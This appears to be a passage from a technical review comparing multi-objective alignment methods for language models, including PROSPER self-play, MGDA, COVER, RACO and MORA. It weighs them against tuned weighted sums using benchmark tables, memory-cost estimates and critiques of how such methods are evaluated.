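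Zhang and colleagues describe PROSPER as needing no scalarisation. It has no blended reward or fixed weights, but each update still relies on one number per response, the win rate on the weakest criterion. Using only the weakest criterion can waste training data. If all responses to a prompt satisfy a requirement equally well, the win rate on it stays at 50%. Once the policy's win rate is above 50% on every other criterion, that requirement becomes the weakest, and the prompt gives no training signal because all responses have the same value.

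The convergence theorem guarantees that, after $T$ rounds, at least one round's policy has a value within order $\sqrt{1/T} + \sqrt{C\epsilon}$ of the best possible. Here $\epsilon$ is the error in fitting the squared loss, and $C$ is the largest factor by which the ideal policy raises any response's probability above the reference model's. $C$ can be enormous for long texts. The theorem also assumes that any mixture of two allowed policies is itself allowed, which generally isn't true of neural networks of a fixed size.

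### What PROSPER achieved

Besides the test against overall verdicts described earlier, Zhang and colleagues compared PROSPER with two other ways of using a separate verdict on each checklist item. RLCF (reinforcement learning from checklist feedback) adds up the item scores with weights written by a larger language model. The other is a version of PROSPER in which the opponent is always the unmodified reference model. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, in the last column:

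| Training | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 44.2 | 25.3 | 71.2 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 43.9 | 17.2 | 67.8 |
| PROSPER, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 45.5 | 33.6 | 73.8 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 37.6 | 69.5 |

PROSPER did best on the first three measures. It keeps most of its gain over RLCF when the opponent is fixed, so the adaptive opponent, the part closest to self-play, matters less than the other changes. Correcting for style reduces PROSPER's gain over the untuned model on Arena-Hard from 6.8 points to 1.9. On IFEval, PROSPER did slightly worse than the untuned model, while the version with a fixed opponent did better.

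The comparison with RLCF doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the weighted sum, because RLCF's judge scores responses individually while PROSPER's compares them in pairs.

In a separate test on 500 new prompts, the judge used in training preferred PROSPER's responses to the untuned model's about three quarters of the time and to RLCF's about two thirds of the time. These win rates are averaged over the checklist items, whereas PROSPER is designed to raise the win rate on the worst item. The benchmarks also give only one overall score, so none of these results shows whether PROSPER's weakest criterion improved. Items on the same checklist may also conflict much less than helpfulness and harmlessness do.

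### Related attempts in 2025 and 2026

Few methods combine self-play with a vector of win rates, and PROSPER is the clearest example for language models. The closest alternatives each leave out part of the idea:

- *Projection Optimization* (2025) uses a target set and projections, and its analysis covers targets that no policy can reach. However, its vector contains average rewards with a KL penalty, not win rates, so it has no opponent.
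- The version of MNPO with separate oracles, by Wu, Huang and colleagues, has opponents and several reward models, but each player still has a single payoff.
- *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* keeps one payoff but changes how the game averages it. Its *risk measures* can give extra weight to bad outcomes, so of two policies with the same average win rate, the one with fewer heavy losses can score higher. The game stays symmetric enough for a model to train against itself.

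### Balanced on average or in every answer

The Blackwell winner balances a policy's average win rates, but its individual answers may not be balanced. Suppose response P scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, Q scores the reverse, and R scores 9 on both. If the judge always picks the higher score, R loses every comparison with P on helpfulness and every comparison with Q on harmlessness. Always answering R can't guarantee a win rate above zero on either criterion, while a coin flip between P and Q guarantees at least 25% on each. For a target of one half on both, the coin flip is the only Blackwell winner, and no convex target set makes always answering R strictly better than the coin flip.

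This happens because the judge's verdicts ignore the size of each difference. If each point of difference instead moved the win probability 5 percentage points away from one half, always answering R would guarantee 45%, while the coin flip would still guarantee only 25%. PROSPER's judge uses a five-point scale, so its verdicts include some information about the size of the difference.

Another solution is to combine the criteria for each response before averaging. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* allows a risk measure to be applied across groups, such as annotators or types of harm. If the groups were criteria and the measure counted only the worst one, R would do best even with a judge that always picks the higher-scoring response. Against the coin flip, R wins 50% of its comparisons on each criterion. P wins 75% on helpfulness but only 25% on harmlessness, and Q does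 the reverse, so both have a worst win rate of 25%.

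## Costs and gains compared with a tuned weighted sum

A method that keeps objectives separate is worth its extra computation only if it improves on the obvious alternative, which is to train several models on ordinary weighted sums with different weights and keep the best one. Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, argued about this comparison in 2022 and 2023, and MGDA was one of the disputed methods.

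### The argument in multi-task learning

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) retested five optimisers that adjust the tasks' gradients and found that none consistently beat a plain sum of the losses. Many earlier papers had reported that such optimisers did better. One of the five was PCGrad, which removes the part of each task's gradient that conflicts with another task's. The tests covered overlapping handwritten digits, 40 attributes of faces, street scenes, and sets of 10 and 50 simulated robot tasks. The plain sum gave every task the same weight, but it was used with standard techniques against overfitting, such as early stopping.

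The optimisers were also slower than the plain sum. On the face data, PCGrad took about 35 times as long, and the other methods at most 2.4 times as long. On the 50 robot tasks, a plain-sum run took about 15 hours, while PCGrad, MGDA and one other method took more than a week.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that the optimisers looked better in earlier work because they reduce overfitting. MGDA can stop at any Pareto critical point, often before the total loss reaches its minimum, which has a similar effect to early stopping. For the robot tasks, they stored more past experience, normalised the rewards differently and penalised large parameter values in the policy network. With these changes, the plain sum did about as well as PCGrad.

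Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the weights as well. They trained models to translate from English into two languages, keeping the models small so that the languages would compete for capacity. For each pair of languages, they trained 54 models, covering nine mixing proportions and six learning rates. MGDA, PCGrad and the other optimisers reached points on the front these models formed but none beyond it. In most runs, the weights that the optimisers chose hardly changed during training.

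With French and Romanian, the optimisers did worse than the weighted sum on test data. The dataset had 41 million French examples and 610,000 Romanian ones. Weights close to 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best results on both languages at once, but the optimisers stayed near equal weights.

Computing a separate gradient for each language cut training speed from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. With the weighted sum, a model four times as deep trained at 5.5 steps per second and improved the whole Pareto front. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model can similarly start from a larger one, but a larger model costs more every time someone uses it.

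Xin and colleagues also explain how weak baselines can make new methods look like improvements. They simulated a common kind of search that tries only three learning rates, each ten times the last. The choice of those three values changed the results six to seven times as much as the random seed did, measured by standard deviation. Repeating an experiment with several seeds therefore doesn't show that the baseline had a good learning rate. On the face data, published error rates for MGDA ranged from 8.25% to 10.82%. In Xin and colleagues' own tests, MGDA, PCGrad and the weighted sum were all between 9.2% and 9.6%.

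### A compromise that tuning cannot find

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) replied in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that tuning can't help when no weights produce the desired compromise. They studied linear networks too small to fit all the tasks.

In an example with three tasks and one hidden unit, no choice of weights gives the best balanced network the highest weighted sum, even though no other network dominates it. A network's score on a task is the share of the target it explains, and each pair of targets has a correlation of −0.25. The balanced network explains 36% of every target. A specialised network can explain 83% of one target and 21% of each of the others. The three specialised networks, one for each task, average 42% on every task, so for any weights at least one of them has a weighted sum of 42% or more.

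Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in data from a robot, where the network predicted three torques. They trained 100,000 networks with random weights on the three tasks, and most did well on only one or two. MGDA found balanced solutions that none of the weighted sums had reached. In their theory, the chance that weighted sums can reach the whole Pareto front falls exponentially as the number of randomly chosen tasks grows.

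They don't dispute Xin and colleagues' measurements or recommend a particular optimiser. They also give a remedy that keeps the weighted sum and chooses between several networks at random. In the example, a random choice among the three specialised networks explains 42% of each target on average, more than the balanced network does.

This objection matters little when the goal is a good average, because a language model already chooses its responses at random. It matters more if each response must be balanced, or if the model is too small to represent the right mixture.

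The causes of conflict also differ between multi-task learning and preference fine-tuning. A large enough network can often do every task well, but no increase in size lets it satisfy two preference objectives that favour opposite responses to the same prompt. *PiKE* (2025), a study of how to mix training data, reports that task gradients rarely conflict in large-scale language model training. That result supports simple sums for mixing data from different tasks, but it is weak evidence about preference pairs with opposite labels.

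### Tests on language models

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* independently tests nine existing algorithms alongside its own method, COVER. Its main experiments used reinforcement learning to train three models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. A run counted as showing interference if one objective fell well below its peak while another improved. This happened in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell.

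Qwen2.5-1.5B reached a final accuracy of 53.5% when trained on accuracy alone, but only 35.9% when trained on an equally weighted sum of all three rewards. In single runs, accuracy fell further from its peak with MGDA (42 percentage points) than with the sum (14 points). With Qwen3-1.7B, however, only the sum showed interference. PAMA failed to learn with either model, which is a further reason to treat He and Maghsudi's results with caution.

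The paper derives a rule for when a sum harms an objective. Let $s = \sum_j w_j r_j$ be the weighted total of the rewards. After a small training step of size $\eta$, the average reward on objective $m$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}(r_m, s)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = \sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

An objective therefore improves if responses with a high total also tend to score well on it. Suppose accuracy has a variance of 0.04 across a model's responses, conciseness has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is −0.05. With equal weights, the covariance between accuracy and the total is $0.5\times0.04 - 0.5\times0.05 = -0.005$, so accuracy falls. With a weight of 0.6 on accuracy, the covariance is $0.024 - 0.020 = 0.004$, so accuracy rises. Conciseness still improves, because its covariance with the total is 0.07, so this modest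 change of weights improves both objectives, as MGDA is meant to do.

The rule covers only one step, and it missed some of the declines in the experiments. On the mathematics problems, accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance with the total was almost never negative.

COVER applies the rule by raising an objective's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target. Over three seeds, its best setting raised the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 35.8% to 43.5%, while the conciseness score fell from 0.96 to 0.86. The weight on accuracy had reached 74% of the total by then, so part of the gain may come from using a better weight rather than from changing it during training. On an instruction-following test, COVER scored within 0.03 of the equally weighted sum on every objective.

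*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) also adjusts the weights during training, and reports better Pareto fronts than several fixed weightings under two reinforcement learning algorithms. The weight on conciseness soon settled at about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy, which was harder to learn. However, in the COVER experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy under dynamic weighting fell from a peak of 67% to 51%. The advantage of dynamic weighting may therefore depend on the model.

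We can learn less about tuning from the tests with DPO losses, because Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested the fixed weighted sum only with equal weights and used the same learning rate throughout. Of the several methods they compared on Gemma-2-2B, only MGDA-Decoupled produced a statistically significant gain, raising the overall score by 2.3 percentage points over the starting model. They suggest that DPO's pull towards the reference model may reduce conflict between the objectives, because all of them share it. If so, a strong KL penalty would leave less conflict for MGDA to correct.

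The comparison by Chen and colleagues of RACO and weighted-loss DPO at matching weights was closer, but it found few clear differences.

### What each method costs

The table compares typical versions of each method. SPPO's figures are for one training round with five responses per prompt. The other methods use DPO losses or, for MOPO, preference labels from a fixed dataset.

| Cost | SPPO | Weighted sum | MGDA | CAGrad type (RACO) | Constrained (MOPO) |
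|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New responses per prompt | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge calls per prompt | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward models | None, but one preference model | None | None | None | None |
| Gradients in memory for $m$ objectives | 1 | 1 | $m$ | $m$ | 1 |
| Runs for $n$ points on a front | $n$, each with a different oracle | $n$ | No weights to vary | $n$ | $n$, each with different floors |

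SPPO's experiments used about 60,000 prompts over three rounds, which comes to 300,000 responses and 1.5 million comparisons. This was practical because PairRM is small, but using a large model as judge would need much more compute. The other methods need labels for each objective before training, and the table doesn't include the cost of collecting them.

The zeros come from using a fixed dataset, not from keeping the objectives separate. GAPO and Safe RLHF sample new responses and use a separate model to score each objective. Reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of the same scores also requires both.

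Tracing a Pareto front multiplies the tuning required. Xin and colleagues trained 54 models to cover only two tasks, varying the weights and one other setting. A weight-conditioned model such as Panacea can cover many trade-offs in one training run.

### Two gradients for a 7-billion-parameter model

A gradient has one entry for each parameter, so the gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB in 16-bit (two-byte) numbers. A weighted sum requires storing only one gradient, because training can add each objective's contribution to the same block of memory. *WePM* (2026), a method for models that work with both text and images, computes its joint update this way, processing one task's batch at a time. MGDA and RACO have to compare the objectives' gradients before combining them, so they need 28 GB for two objectives.

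The extra 14 GB is a small part of the total. Full fine-tuning with Adam in a common mixed-precision setup needs approximately the following:

| Item | Memory |
|---|---|
| Model parameters, 16-bit | 14 GB |
| Precise copy of the parameters, 32-bit | 28 GB |
| Adam's two running averages, 32-bit | 56 GB |
| Frozen reference model, 16-bit | 14 GB |
| One gradient, 16-bit | 14 GB |
| **Total for a weighted sum** | **126 GB** |
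| Second gradient | 14 GB |
| **Total for MGDA or RACO** | **140 GB** |

Excluding the intermediate results that training stores for each batch, memory use rises by 11% for two objectives and 44% for five. If the developer trains only a low-rank adapter with 40 million parameters, each extra gradient takes just 80 MB.

He and Maghsudi describe MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad as inefficient for large models and say that PAMA needs about as much computation as training on a single objective. For two objectives, time is likely to be a bigger problem than memory. If both objectives label the same pairs, a weighted sum needs one backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient), while separate gradients need two. If each objective has its own pairs, the weighted sum also has to process every pair, so the difference largely disappears. Choosing the weights adds little time, as Vári-Kakas and colleagues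 found that comparing four gradients took negligible time next to computing them.

Developers can also spread the gradients over several processors. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* gives each processor one objective and resolves conflicts separately within each block of the gradient.

That paper also points out that its theorems cover steps taken directly along the combined gradient, while its experiments pass that gradient to AdamW, a version of Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter. This can undo the correction. For the gradients $(4, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$, MGDA's direction is about $(0.154, 0.769)$, which lowers both losses equally. Adam's first step changes every parameter by about the same amount, so it follows $(1, 1)$, which lowers the first loss at a rate of 4 but doesn't lower the second.

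### How the measure can choose the winner

Hypervolume reduces a front to one number, but that number depends on the *reference point*, the corner from which we measure the dominated region. Suppose method A produces two models, with scores of (0.7, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.7), and method B produces one, with scores of (0.65, 0.65). A's hypervolume is 0.45 and B's is 0.42 when measured from (0, 0), but A's is 0.050 and B's is 0.063 when measured from (0.4, 0.4). Neither front dominates the other, so which method appears better depends on the reference point.

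Adding a model never lowers the hypervolume, so a method with more runs or settings also has an advantage. Plotting only the models that no other model dominates has a similar effect, because some of them are undominated only because of lucky measurement errors. A fair comparison would give each method the same number of runs, choose the models using one set of prompts and plot their scores on another.

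Single scores are even more sensitive to how the evaluator weights the objectives. In the first section's example, model P wins 70% of comparisons on helpfulness and 50% on harmlessness, while Q wins 55% and 65%. With weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, P scores 62 and Q scores 59. If the weights are swapped, P scores 58 and Q scores 61. Xin and colleagues saw such a reversal in their translation tests, where MGDA ranked above PCGrad when French had a weight of 0.9 but below it when the two languages had equal weight.

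A model judge that gives one overall verdict also weights the objectives, but those weights are hidden. A method can therefore win because its trade-off happens to match the judge's. This may have affected the comparison of RACO with its baselines, where the judge's instructions put harmlessness first.

Separate verdicts on each objective avoid this problem, but the opponent's responses can still favour a particular trade-off. Vári-Kakas and colleagues asked their judge about each objective separately, but they compared every model with the response that had the highest total score in the dataset, so a more balanced response with a lower total was never the opponent.

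GAPO's main experiment uses the same reward models for training and testing, which can favour the method that best exploits the models' errors. A separate judge can reveal this exploitation if it doesn't share those errors.

### When the prompts limit the trade-off

A better optimiser can't find a good compromise if the training data contain none. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that this problem is common and comes from the prompts.

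They sampled 16, 32 or 64 responses from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model for each prompt in a safety dataset and a helpfulness dataset. Each DPO pair used the highest-reward safe response as the winner and the lowest-reward unsafe response as the loser. If no response was unsafe, the loser was the lowest-reward safe response. They trained on both datasets at once or on one after the other.

| Training data | Samples per prompt | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
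|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Safety only | – | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | – | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| Both at once | 16 | 99.5% | 54.4% |
| Both at once | 32 | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Both at once | 64 | 99.4% | 54.3% |
| In sequence | 16 | 99.8% | 39.6% |
| In sequence | 32 | 97.9% | 34.4% |
| In sequence | 64 | 97.5% | 46.4% |

With joint training, helpfulness stayed at 53% to 54% no matter how many responses the researchers sampled. On the safety prompts, more than 30% of responses received the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling more didn't change this. Huang and colleagues conclude that prompts that test only safety limit how helpful any response can be.

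The evidence for a fixed ceiling is incomplete. All the samples came from the same model, so the limit may come from what that model can write. The experiments also varied the number of samples but not the proportions of safety and helpfulness data, which act as weights. In sequential training, increasing the samples from 32 to 64 raised the helpfulness win rate by 12 percentage points, so extra samples may sometimes help.

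Their remedy, called MORA, changes the prompts. It finds prompts for which the target model's average helpfulness score is low and has a language model combine each with a prompt that has a different purpose. For example, a question about stealing cars might become a request for advice on protecting a car from thieves. The target model then answers several versions of the new prompt. To improve helpfulness, MORA looks for versions that produce both safe and unsafe responses, picks the one with the largest gap between the best safe response and the worst unsafe one, and uses those two responses as the DPO pair. Each winning response must therefore meet a safety floor, whereas MOPO's floors apply to averages.

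In a test with safety data and UltraFeedback, the results were:

| Method | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on mixed data | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| RSDPO-W | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

RSDPO-W builds its preference pairs by sampling and filtering responses. Compared with ordinary DPO, it raised harmlessness by 38 points and lowered helpfulness by only one point, so choosing better pairs can remove much of the apparent conflict between the two. MORA then improved both scores.

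MORA was trained on different data from the other methods, so its advantage doesn't show that it resolves conflicts better. Huang and colleagues replaced the pure safety data with 5,856 new examples, while the baselines used existing data. Training a weighted sum and RACO on MORA's data would show how much conflict remains for an optimiser to resolve. The tests also measured safety and helpfulness on separate sets of prompts, so they don't show how often one answer was both safe and helpful. Users will still send the original prompts, some of which have no response that is both safe and fully compliant.

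### Fixed weights in practice

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* describes weighted sums as the usual practice in language model alignment and cites a 2025 paper on Kimi, a family of language models, as an example that uses fixed weights.

*WePM* also keeps its weights fixed rather than adapting them to recent progress on each loss, because measuring that progress takes extra computation and a falling loss may not reflect the abilities the developer wants. An objective's influence depends on how many batches it has as well as its weight. In each step, task $i$ contributes $n_i \lambda_i \bar q_i$ to the update, where $n_i$ is the number of batches from the task, $\lambda_i$ is its weight and $\bar q_i$ is its average gradient. Doubling the number of batches therefore has the same average effect as doubling the weight, so a developer who reports equal weights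 may still have favoured one objective by using more batches from it.

### Self-play against direct methods

The papers that introduced SPPO and RACO don't compare self-play with direct multi-objective optimisation. Zhang and colleagues come closer by testing PROSPER with overall and separate verdicts. Their results suggest that keeping the criteria apart can help within self-play, but don't show whether self-play justifies the resources it needs compared with RACO or a weighted sum on a fixed dataset.

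A direct test would start all the methods from the same model and use the same prompts and judge. The fixed-data methods would need as many labelled comparisons as self-play uses, since otherwise self-play might do better only because it received more feedback. The baselines would also need to include a weighted sum trained on fresh responses, to separate the benefit of fresh responses from the benefit of playing a game.
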